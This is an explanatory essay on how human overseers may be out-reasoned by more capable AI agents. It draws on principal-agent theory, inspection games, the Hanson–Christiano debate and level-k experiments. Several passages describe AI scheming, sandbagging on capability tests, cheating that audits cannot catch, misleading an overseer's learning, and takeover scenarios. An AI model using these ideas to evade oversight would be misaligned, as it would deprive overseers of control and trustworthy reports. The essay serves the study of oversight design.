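# Strategic sophistication asymmetry between human overseers and more capable AI agents

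## What does the theory of delegation assume about the two sides' reasoning?

Delegation means handing a task to someone else. A landowner lets a farm to a tenant, a client gives a case to a lawyer, or a company has an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) work on its software. Whoever delegates the task wants it done well, but whoever does it may have other goals too, and usually nobody can watch all of the work. Economists have studied this for about half a century as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. When the agent is an AI system, the principal is more often called an overseer, but the role is the same.

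The standard advice to the overseer is to work out how the agent would respond to each possible set of rules, and then to choose the rules whose response suits her best. This is reasonable advice for a landlord and a tenant who are about equally clever. It is less clear how well it works when the agent can reason further ahead than the overseer, or can see options that she cannot. Strategic sophistication means how well a player can work out the other side's responses and how much of the range of possible moves it can see. People who oversee very capable AI agents may have less of it than the agents do.

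### The principal-agent model

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in the standard textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, argue that delegation is difficult only because the parties have different aims and the agent also has information that the overseer lacks. If the two sides wanted the same thing, they would only have to share information efficiently. If they wanted different things but the overseer could see everything, she could write a contract that fixed the agent's every action, and she would lose nothing by delegating.

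The agent's extra information mainly takes two forms. The agent may know something about itself or the job that the overseer does not, such as what the work costs (hidden knowledge), or it may do things she cannot observe (hidden action, also called moral hazard). Adam Smith recorded an early case of hidden action, which Laffont and Martimort quote. French landowners supplied their sharecroppers with cattle and complained that the sharecroppers used the animals for carting, where they kept all the profit, instead of for cultivation, where they had to share it. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought some of this was unavoidable. He wrote in 1968 that people choose an agent for its specialized knowledge, and so "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

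In the model, the overseer first announces a rule, such as a pay scheme, a contract or an audit policy. The agent sees the rule and decides whether to take the job on those terms. It then acts, and the rule determines what each side gets. The agent plays what game theorists call a best response, the strategy that serves it best given what the other player does. The overseer predicts the agent's best response to each available rule and picks the rule with the best result for herself. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) describes the outcome as an equilibrium consisting of the optimal rule and the agent's optimal strategy against it. Economists often call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed that a firm competing with one rival gains if it can commit to a level of production before the rival chooses.

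Laffont and Martimort explicitly assume that both sides are fully rational and maximize their own expected payoff. The overseer may not know the agent's private information, but she knows the probability of each thing it might be. She moves first and anticipates what the agent will do. The probabilities are also common knowledge, which means that both sides know them, each side knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

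### The inspection game

Inspection games illustrate these demands. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them quickly. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. In the simplest version, an overseer decides whether to audit a piece of work and an agent decides whether to cheat on it.

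Suppose the overseer loses 1 whenever she audits and 10 if the agent cheats and she doesn't audit. An audit always stops the harm in time. The agent gains 2 if it cheats undetected, loses 8 if an audit catches it, and gets 0 if it complies, whether or not she audits.

| | Agent complies | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −8 |
| Overseer does not audit | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −10, agent +2 |

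When the overseer and the agent choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent complies, the overseer would rather not audit. If she doesn't audit, the agent would rather cheat. If it cheats, she would rather audit, and if she audits, it would rather comply. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that this cycle is why both players end up randomizing.

They settle at an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer audits. Cheating then gives the agent an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 2 − 10*p*, which equals the 0 it gets from complying when *p* is 20%. Let *q* be the chance that the agent cheats. Auditing gives the overseer −1 whatever the agent does, and not auditing gives her −10*q* on average, so she is indifferent when *q* is 10%. At these rates, neither side can gain by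 changing its own strategy. The overseer expects −1 and the agent expects 0.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the overseer raises the penalty from 8 to 18, the agent still cheats 10% of the time, but the overseer's own audit rate falls from 20% to 10%.

The overseer could also ignore the agent's reasoning and do just as well. A player's security level, or maximin payoff, is the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the other player does. Always auditing guarantees the overseer −1, and auditing any less often exposes her to a lower payoff, so her security level is −1. Her equilibrium payoff is also −1, so when the two sides move simultaneously, her knowledge of the agent gives her no higher payoff than always auditing would.

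Commitment changes this. It means fixing a rule in advance, visibly and bindingly; *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) specifies that the commitment is irrevocable and that the other player observes it before choosing. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that the idea fits inspection naturally, because an inspector can announce a policy while a violator can hardly announce a violation. Here is what happens when the overseer binds herself to various audit rates:

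| Committed audit rate | Agent's expected gain from cheating | Agent's best response | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.0 | cheat | −10.00 |
| 19% | +0.1 | cheat | −8.29 |
| 21% | −0.1 | comply | −0.21 |
| 30% | −1.0 | comply | −0.30 |
| 100% | −8.0 | comply | −1.00 |

At a 21% audit rate, the agent complies and the overseer's only loss comes from occasional audits. She audits about as often as she did in the simultaneous game and loses about a fifth as much. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the general two-by-two case and explains why she should audit slightly more often than the rate at which the agent is indifferent. At exactly 20% the agent has no reason to prefer complying, but any increase gives it one, so the overseer can bring her payoff as close as she likes to −0.20. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir,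 2010) proves for a wide class of games that a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

But the overseer must be bound by her commitment. Once the agent has decided to comply, an audit is only a loss to her, so she would prefer to skip it, and an agent that expects this will cheat. Von Stengel therefore imagines the inspector using a "roulette wheel", a randomizing device whose odds the other side can verify, to decide each time whether to inspect.

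### What the overseer had to know

To find the 21%, the overseer had to know the agent's payoffs, because the 20% threshold comes entirely from its gain of 2 and its loss of 8. She also had to know every action available to the agent, which game theory calls its strategy space. Finally, she had to work out its best response to every rule she might announce, including the rules she did not choose.

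An overseer who sets her audit rate too low can lose heavily. Suppose the agent's gain from undetected cheating is 3 and not 2. The threshold rises to 3/11, or about 27%, so an overseer who has committed to 21% now faces an agent that cheats every time. Her expected payoff is −8.11, far worse than the −1 she would get by auditing everything. Because the optimal rate is just above the threshold, a modest error about the agent can lose her many times what she gains from commitment. An overseer with any doubts should therefore audit somewhat more often. In this game, if 21% would have been enough to deter cheating, auditing at 30% lowers her payoff by only 0.09.

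An error in the list of actions is harder to guard against. If the agent can also cheat in a way that audits do not catch, gaining 1 while the overseer loses 10 whether or not she audits, no audit rate deters it. At a 21% audit rate, her expected payoff is −10.21. Always auditing, which seemed to guarantee −1, now gives her −11 because she loses 1 from the audit and 10 from the harm. Her security level in the true game is −10, which she reaches by never auditing. She could calculate the original guarantee without predicting the agent's choice, but it held only if her list of the agent's possible actions was complete.

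The best response was easy to work out here because the agent had only one decision to make, but the problem quickly gets harder. Von Stengel studies inspectors who have a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, against an opponent that can count their visits. In the smallest case, there is one audit for two days, the same gain of 2 and penalty of 8, and an agent that wants to cheat just once. The overseer has to start with the second day, when the agent will cheat safely if she has already used her audit and comply if she still has it. She needs this to work out the agent's choice on the first day, which is to cheat at once or to wait in case she uses her audit that day. The agent is indifferent if she audits on the first day with probability 1/6, since cheating at once then brings it 5/6 × 2 − 1/6 × 8, or 1/3, and waiting brings it 1/6 × 2, which is also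 1/3. With more days and more audits, the chain of reasoning gets longer. Von Stengel shows that against a committed inspector the other side behaves lawfully as long as any inspections remain, and violates at every opportunity once they have run out.

### Three handicaps

Philosophers and economists who study bounded rationality, the reasoning of agents with limited information and computing power, start from an ideal that real agents fall short of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes that ideal as complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve the resulting optimization problem. An overseer of a more sophisticated agent can fall short of it in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

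The overseer may be unable to compute the agent's best response even though she knows the game completely. In chess, for example, both players can see every legal move, but the weaker one still cannot work out what the stronger one will do. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the same difficulty about betting on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so a perfectly rational bettor would know it too, but for a real one the calculation may cost more than the prize. An overseer in this position can at least know that an answer exists and that she does not have it.

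The overseer may reason fewer steps than the agent does. In the game without commitment, she might conclude that she can stop auditing because the agent has complied every time. An agent that foresees this complies until she stops and then cheats, and she loses 10. She was capable of each step in the argument, but she reasoned one step less than the agent did. (Models of level-*k* reasoning rank players by how many such steps they take.) As a result, she makes a definite but false prediction, and she cannot tell from her own reasoning that it is false.

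Commitment partly relieves this handicap. An overseer who commits to a visible rate only has to reason one step ahead, to how the agent will respond, and the agent has nothing left to outguess. This helps only while she keeps the rate fixed. If she revises it based on what she observes, the agent has a reason to influence what she observes. Wu and colleagues build their model around this problem. Their agent cares about future rewards and may misreport its private information now to mislead the principal's learning, so they have to delay the principal's use of what she learns to leave the agent little to gain from misreporting.

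Or the overseer may be unable to list the agent's strategies, as in the inspection game, where she did not have the undetectable way of cheating in mind. Economists call this unawareness, as opposed to being unsure about an option one has in mind. Even if she calculates perfectly and reasons as deeply as the agent, her answer is wrong because she has analyzed a different game, and more time to calculate with the same list would not help.

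The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Everything a software agent can do is in some sense a sequence of commands, so an overseer could say that she has "listed" all of its possible actions. But she cannot tell which sequences amount to cheating, and that looks like a failure to compute. The classification depends on how coarsely one describes the actions. I think the difference still matters in practice wherever an overseer has to write rules for categories of behavior, because she cannot write a rule for a category that never occurred to her.

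### Why private information is a milder problem

The economic theory of delegation studies an agent who knows more than the overseer, but its standard model covers only a limited kind of ignorance. In Laffont and Martimort's basic example, the agent's cost per unit is either low or high. The overseer doesn't know which, but she knows both figures and the probability of each.

For example, the agent's cost might be 4 or 6 per unit, and the principal might plan to order 10 units from a high-cost agent for 60. A low-cost agent could claim to have high costs, accept the same contract and make a profit of 20. To get it to choose the contract meant for it, she must let it earn at least that much, which economists call an information rent. The rent equals the difference in unit cost multiplied by the quantity she orders from the high-cost agent, so she can reduce it by ordering less from that agent,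 but she then loses some useful production. Although she doesn't know the agent's cost when she makes her offer, she can calculate how much she expects to lose by not knowing it and choose the contracts that minimize that loss.

The same goes for the inspection game. Suppose the agent gains either 2 or 3 from undetected cheating, and the overseer knows the odds of each. Inspecting at a rate of 28% deters both kinds of agent and gives her an expected loss of 0.28. At a rate of 21%, she expects to lose 0.21 against the milder agent and 8.11 against the greedier one, so 28% is better whenever the chance of the greedier agent exceeds about 0.9%. Because she knows the possible gains and their odds, she can guard against the greedier agent, and not knowing which agent she faces adds at most 0.07 to her expected loss.

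An overseer cannot calculate the expected loss from any of the three handicaps in this way. If she cannot compute the best response, she has no list of possible answers with probabilities attached, unless she makes one up. If she stops reasoning too early, she sees no uncertainty to guard against. If she has never thought of an action, she cannot assign it even a small probability.

Contract theory does cover incomplete contracts, and Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on them. This work starts from the fact that no contract can specify every eventuality, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' summary, *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics*. In the tradition that Laffont and Martimort describe, however, both parties typically share the relevant information once events have unfolded, but no court can verify it. The overseer can therefore understand the situation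 completely even though the contract is incomplete.

Economists have also relaxed the assumption of full rationality, but in this textbook they relax it for the agent, not the principal. In their final chapter, Laffont and Martimort list "the complete rationality of all players" among the key assumptions of the earlier chapters. They then consider agents who make small random mistakes when choosing a contract, or who compare only neighboring contracts instead of the whole menu. The principal who designs the menu remains fully rational, and in the case of random mistakes she even knows their probability distribution. Yet Laffont and Martimort also give the principal's own bounded rationality in the face of complex problems as one reason for delegating at all.

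## Does economic theory say that smarter agents are more dangerous?

Economists have mostly assumed that the principal is fully rational, so they have said little about an overseer who reasons less well than her agent. This gap became a point of dispute in AI safety in 2019. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. In his account, the systems get very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, and these goals drift away from what people want. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, until people can no longer recover if many of them fail at once.

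In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) took this as a claim about agents and principals. He argued that it didn't fit what economists know, because they already study extremely smart agents and find that these agents do only modest harm.

### Agency rents and the child monarch

An overseer must pay an agent at least enough to cover its costs. An agency rent is what the agent gets beyond that because the overseer and rival agents can't see everything it knows and does. One example is the information rent of the low-cost agent who could pass for a high-cost one. An agent can also earn a rent when the overseer can't see how hard it works. Suppose hard work costs the agent 10 and raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3. The overseer sees only whether the task succeeded, and she can pay a bonus for success but can't impose a fine for failure. Hard work adds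 only 1/3 to the agent's chance of getting the bonus, so the bonus must be at least 30 to make hard work worthwhile. With a bonus of 30, the agent collects 20 on average for work that costs it 10, so its rent is 10.

Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI agents do twice as much for people, people lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation and are still better off. On his reading, Christiano's argument requires the losses to grow so much faster that people end up worse off than they were without the agents. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate with each other, but Hanson says they have not found that greater intelligence does. They typically model "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents", and the rents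 in those models are still modest.

Hanson also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better, though he doesn't present this as a proof. He claims that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different from other agents has the burden of arguing for it.

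### What the models leave out

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examines whether the economic models bear on AI risk at all. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and make people richer in absolute terms, while people's share of influence over the future shrank. The worst losses would come later, if the enriched systems came into conflict with people. Models of what an agent can earn on a task don't cover what it does with its earnings afterwards.

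In an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a very capable system pursues a simple goal in a way its designers did not foresee, with catastrophic results. This scenario fits the principal-agent model better, and in it delegating itself leaves the overseer far worse off. But in the vast majority of principal-agent models, the overseer knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson conclude that such models rule out this scenario by assumption, and so give little evidence about how likely it is.

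The microeconomist Daniel Garrett commented on an example loosely based on one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. An overseer rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture carbon. The system knows of a chemical reaction that also reduces carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, so the reward gives it an incentive to kill everyone. The model is easy to write down, and Garrett suspects that economists have paid it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. Economists have not shown that such incentives are harmless.

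Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the overseer is more limited than the agent. They searched extensively and spoke with several contract theorists, but found only two. They don't describe how they searched, so the number is only a rough indication. But Takuro Yamashita, another economist they consulted, agreed that such models are rare, because economists' questions usually call for a limited agent. In research on exploitative contracts, for instance, the principal is a firm and the agent is a customer who makes mistakes.

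They add that the results are brittle. Economists reach precise conclusions by specifying the task, the information and the payoffs in detail, and different details can reverse those conclusions. Finding modest rents in one setting is therefore weak evidence about rents in a very different one.

Carlier and Davidson doubt that we would learn much from models in which the overseer is unaware of some actions. In one paper they cite, an employer doesn't realize that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of later profits. The worker does so and the employer loses, as the assumptions already implied. People disagree about whether designers will in fact overlook a catastrophic action, and a modeler has to assume an answer before starting.

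Hanson replied in the comments under their essay that real agency relations surely contain plenty of unawareness. If models without it failed to explain a large part of real agency problems, he wrote, economists would have had good reason to add it. He also argued that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. Carlier responded that the catastrophic scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases. Carlier accepted that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario, but thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

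Hanson seems right that a simple model can be useful. An overseer who suspects that her list is incomplete still has to choose a rule, and a model could help her compare rules even though it can't identify what she has missed. But his argument from the gap in the literature is weaker. Ordinary unawareness may be a minor problem between a landlord and a tenant because they are about equally clever.

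### Who enforces the contract?

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, responds to the child monarch example with two historical cases. Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V, but he deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that agents in economic models cause only modest losses because courts and rivals punish them if they go too far. Political agents often escape such punishment, and powerful AI agents might too.

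In the inspection game, an audit rate of 21% deters cheating only because a caught agent loses 8. If nobody can impose that penalty and a caught agent gains nothing, an agent can expect to gain by cheating at every audit rate below 100%. At a 21% audit rate, the overseer's expected loss would then rise from 0.21 to 8.11.

Armstrong's cases are a selected sample, as a reader pointed out in the comments. To learn whether a gap in wisdom matters, one would have to compare how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. The objection is also more about power than about reasoning, since an agent with an army can seize control without outthinking anyone.

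Carlier and Davidson agree that most of the literature assumes enforceable contracts. They find this assumption plausible for AI agents about as smart as people, or where other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They also argue that people would promptly stop using AI agents if they could not enforce contracts with them. That seems too optimistic. One reader answered that an agent might hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it, or that people might keep using it because the benefits outweighed the losses they could see. Another suggested that the real "contract" with an AI system is the motivation its developers give it, which no court has to enforce, but noted that people may not understand the resulting program.

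### Are smarter agents easier to predict?

Hanson's main premise is that economists have already studied infinitely smart agents. But in the models he has in mind, the principal is just as rational and neither side's intelligence varies, so the models can't show the effect of a gap in intelligence. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that the statement that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more problematic would be true even if nobody had studied the question.

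Hanson said in another online exchange that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents exist, and that they show no huge added rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, he supplied search results and then three papers. The commenter found that in all three, either only the agent was limited or both sides were equally limited.

The inspection game can substitute for the missing comparison. Against a perfectly rational agent, an overseer who audits 21% of the time loses 0.21, because the agent always complies. Suppose a less capable agent is careless and cheats 5% of the time whatever the audit rate. The overseer's expected loss rises to about 0.61, because her audits miss most of the cheating. As long as she is right about the possible actions and payoffs, the smarter agent is easier to predict and leads to a smaller expected loss, as Hanson would expect.

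But suppose the agent could also use the method of cheating that no audit catches, from which it gains 1 and the overseer loses 10. The careless agent never thinks of this method, but the smarter one might. If the probability that it does exceeds about 4%, the overseer does better with the careless agent. Greater intelligence makes the agent less prone to mistakes but more likely to find actions the overseer has not listed. Economists who fix the list in advance capture only the first effect, so the dispute is largely about how good the overseer's own model of the game is.

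Even with a complete list, a smarter agent can be harder to manage. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) study an agent who wants a request granted but has limited ability to understand the rule for granting it. The principal publishes a questionnaire and commits to accepting certain answers. If she makes it complex enough, she can treat honest applicants as she wishes and almost eliminate a dishonest one's chance of success. An agent who fully understood the rule could give whichever answers it accepts. This counts against Hanson's summary of the literature, though the principal in the model starts out cleverer than the agent, and a smarter agent only removes that advantage.

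*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) gives Hanson some support. It proves that a principal's payoff from delegating can fall when the agent becomes better informed, but that the agent's added information never hurts a principal who chooses optimally between delegating and acting herself, because she can always decline to delegate. This protection depends on her judging correctly when to decline, and an overseer with a false picture of the agent's options may delegate when she should not.

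### Newer models of AI agents

Economists and computer scientists now apply agency theory directly to AI agents. Most of them assume that the overseer can't observe the agent well but can reason without limit.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor, either a person or a language model, that divides a task among several AI agents. The paper uses principal-agent theory to explain scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. If the system is already acting against the supervisor and hiding it, the paper classifies this as moral hazard. If the system behaves well for now to win trust that it can exploit later, the paper classifies this as adverse selection, the economists' term for when an agent conceals its type before the parties agree terms.

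Rauba and colleagues describe a supervisor who has trouble seeing what the agents do but no trouble reasoning about it. Each agent works from information that the others don't have, some of its reasoning happens in internal computations that nobody can read, and checking everything may take longer than doing the task. In their worked example, an employer can't observe whether a gold miner works hard. The employer reasons backward from the miner's choice, finds the smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile, and raises expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption that AI agents maximize a payoff by arguing that developers train them to optimize objectives. They do not ask whether a supervisor could work out what a much more capable optimizer would do.

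Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model an overseer who is unsure about both the agent's aims and its capabilities. She still knows every action that any agent could take, assigns probabilities to the possible types of agent, and can calculate how each type would respond. Under these assumptions, the paper comes close to a direct answer on whether smarter agents are more dangerous.

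Their example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. The AI always wants to go further than the overseer would like, by an amount they call its bias, and she can cap how far it goes, for instance with a spending limit. On their scale, if she knew the agent's bias and capability, she would set the cap at 1 minus the bias, or at the capability if that is lower. Suppose a strong agent has capability 0.95 and bias 0.3, and a weak one has capability 0.8 and bias 0.1. She would like to cap the strong agent at 0.7 and the weak one at 0.8, but the strong agent can fail the test on purpose and get the looser cap. If the biases are swapped, she would like to cap the strong agent at 0.9 and the weak one at 0.7. The strong agent then has no reason to fail the test, since failing would get it the tighter cap, and the weak agent isn't capable enough to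 pass.

They prove that when bias falls with capability, testing gives the overseer as good a result as knowing the agent's type from the start. When bias rises with capability, testing gives her no better result than setting a single cap for all agents. In this model, then, whether testing helps her manage more capable agents depends on how bias varies with capability. The theory doesn't settle that relationship, so establishing it requires evidence about actual AI systems.

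Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, such as gaming a performance test. The owner "knows the AI delegate's criterion and anticipates its response" but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. This is closer to Armstrong's worry than to a gap in reasoning. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) does include a gap, but it favors the principal, who knows how the environment works while the agent has the wrong model of it.

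There is also some disagreement about whether rewards influence AI agents at all. Carlier and Davidson thought computing power could replace wages in the models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, while *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent's behavior responds to a contract instead of assuming that the agent plays a best response.

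A few economists give the overseer the weaker position. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) has a principal who is initially unaware of some types of agent. Brunnermeier (2026) goes furthest, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that principal-agent theory normally gives both sides the same description of the possible states and actions, but that AI may bring "asymmetric understanding". An AI agent trained on human writing can anticipate how people will respond, while people systematically misread it because they cannot translate its decision rule into their own concepts.

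Brunnermeier therefore doubts the value of asking an AI agent what type it is, since the same opaque process produces the answer. Bergemann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using tests that an agent can fail on purpose but cannot pass without the ability being tested. Their overseer still has to know what a pass implies about the agent's aims. Brunnermeier calls his comparison with existing theory exploratory. He defines the asymmetry but doesn't solve a model of delegation that includes it, so he doesn't establish how fast an overseer's losses grow as the gap widens, which is what Hanson had asked his opponents to show.

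## How many steps ahead do people and AI models reason?

Estimating how fast an overseer's losses grow as an agent out-reasons her requires measuring how many steps ahead each of them reasons. Economists have measured this in people since the 1990s, mostly by having students play simple games for small prizes. Researchers now give AI models the same games, or versions altered so that the models can't answer from memory.

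### The guessing game

In the best-known of these games, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33. If she expects the others to reason this way and guess 33, she guesses 22, and if she expects them to guess 22, she guesses 15. In the only equilibrium, everyone guesses 0.

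The level-*k* model formalizes these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on, so a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. Players above level 0 respond sensibly to what they expect others to do, but their expectations may be wrong.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), 67 students played the two-thirds version in groups of 15 to 18, with a prize of about $13 per round. Their first guesses averaged 36.7. Almost half guessed near 33 (one step) or 22 (two steps), at most a tenth went three steps or further, and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. The best guess was about 25, so students who stopped after two steps came closer to winning than they would have by guessing 0.

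Each group then played three more rounds and saw the results after each one. The median guess fell from around 30 to between 3 and 10, but the students were reasoning about as many steps ahead as before, from a lower starting point. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common guess was still about two steps down.

A level-*k* player believes that all the others are exactly one level below her, which is an odd thing to be sure of. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace this assumption. In their model, a player who takes *k* steps expects a mixture of players who take fewer steps, and she has the proportions right. She overlooks only the possibility that someone else thinks as far as she does or further. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so a single number, the average, describes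 the whole population. With an average of 1.5 steps, the two models give these guesses:

| Steps taken | Share of players | Level-*k* guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50.0 (average) | 50.0 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-*k* guesses keep falling toward 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22 because even a player who takes many steps expects most of the others to take few. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as opposite ends of one scale. Players at the level-*k* end consider only the level just below their own, while those at the cognitive hierarchy end know the true mix of all the levels below them.

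Averages between 1 and 2 steps fit the results of nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a default for new ones. In the guessing game, the estimated average was 1.0 for a group of 20 chief executives, 1.1 for Nagel's students, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. Each estimate is the value that makes the model reproduce the group's average guess, rather than a direct observation of the players' thinking. The estimates also depend on the game. When the equilibrium is the highest allowed number, the estimated average is close to zero, apparently because people have trouble seeing that they should pick very large numbers.

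### The 11–20 game

A guess of 22 may come from two steps of reasoning or from a hunch. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game in which the steps are easier to identify. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, which requires no thought about the other player. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on, so a request of 17 indicates three steps.

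No single request is an equilibrium, because the other player could always respond to it with something else. In equilibrium, both players randomize so that every request they use earns 20 on average. A request of 19, for instance, earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. A request of 18 requires a 10% chance of 19, and continuing in this way gives the full distribution. Here it is beside the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory:

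| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from 20 | 6–9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

Nearly three-quarters of the students took one, two or three steps. Arad and Rubinstein asked them afterwards to explain their choices. Almost all who had requested 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning of this kind, while those who had requested smaller amounts often said they were guessing. Only one student described a fourth step, and none described a fifth.

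The steps are so simple that difficulty can hardly explain why the students stopped. Arad and Rubinstein tried two variants, one with a more attractive starting point and one in which undercutting cost less, but neither increased the depth of reasoning. Lindner and Sutter got similar results in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game* and saw little learning when people played repeatedly. Under time pressure, choices moved closer to the equilibrium, perhaps by coincidence. People in a hurry are unlikely to be reasoning more deeply, so closeness to equilibrium is a poor measure of depth.

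### Why people stop when they do

A person may stop reasoning because she can't go further or because she thinks the other player won't. In the 11–20 game, six of the students followed the chain of best responses from 20 down to 11 and back to 20, but chose requests within three steps of the start.

Alaoui and Penta (2016) model both causes in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. In their model, people act as if they weigh the effort of another step of reasoning against what they might gain from it. The effort depends on their ability and the gain depends on the payoffs, so the same person may reason further in one game than in another. A player's choice also depends on how far she expects her opponent to reason. If she could take five steps but expects a level-1 opponent, she plays as a level-2 player. An observer who sees a level-2 choice learns that she can take at least two steps, but not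 how many more.

Their experiment varied what players believed about the payoffs and about their opponents, and the results supported the model. But it raised the stakes for both players at once, so a choice that reflected more steps of reasoning could mean that a player thought harder or that she expected her opponent to. Camerer and colleagues report similar, tentative evidence from the guessing game, where the estimated number of steps roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4. Only 14 people played for the larger prize, and other experiments on incentives have had mixed results.

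The average of 1.5 steps describes how people usually play unfamiliar games against strangers for a few dollars, not how far they can reason. An overseer with more at stake and a reason to expect a clever opponent might reason further ahead.

### Can AI models take more steps?

In early results, reasoning models think somewhat further ahead than people. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, took an average of 2.8 steps in the 11–20 game (uncertainty range 1.8 to 4.1). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues guessed around 18 in guessing games where people guess around 37.

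Teo's own experiments, from June 2026, use six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of small open-weight models. Larger models' guesses mostly implied more steps of reasoning, but the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 every time. That is less than one step from a starting point of 50, but exactly two steps from 100, since two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 is 44.44. Any measure of depth depends on where the player starts, which researchers usually have to assume.

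Teo also tested whether the models adjust as a game goes on. Groups of four played ten rounds in which each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less. People typically start by contributing about half and then give roughly one token less each round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Even when the instructions said which round was the last, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning they associate with a type of game and then keep to it. This may not hold for stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models in which the models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, as a player reasoning backward from the end would.

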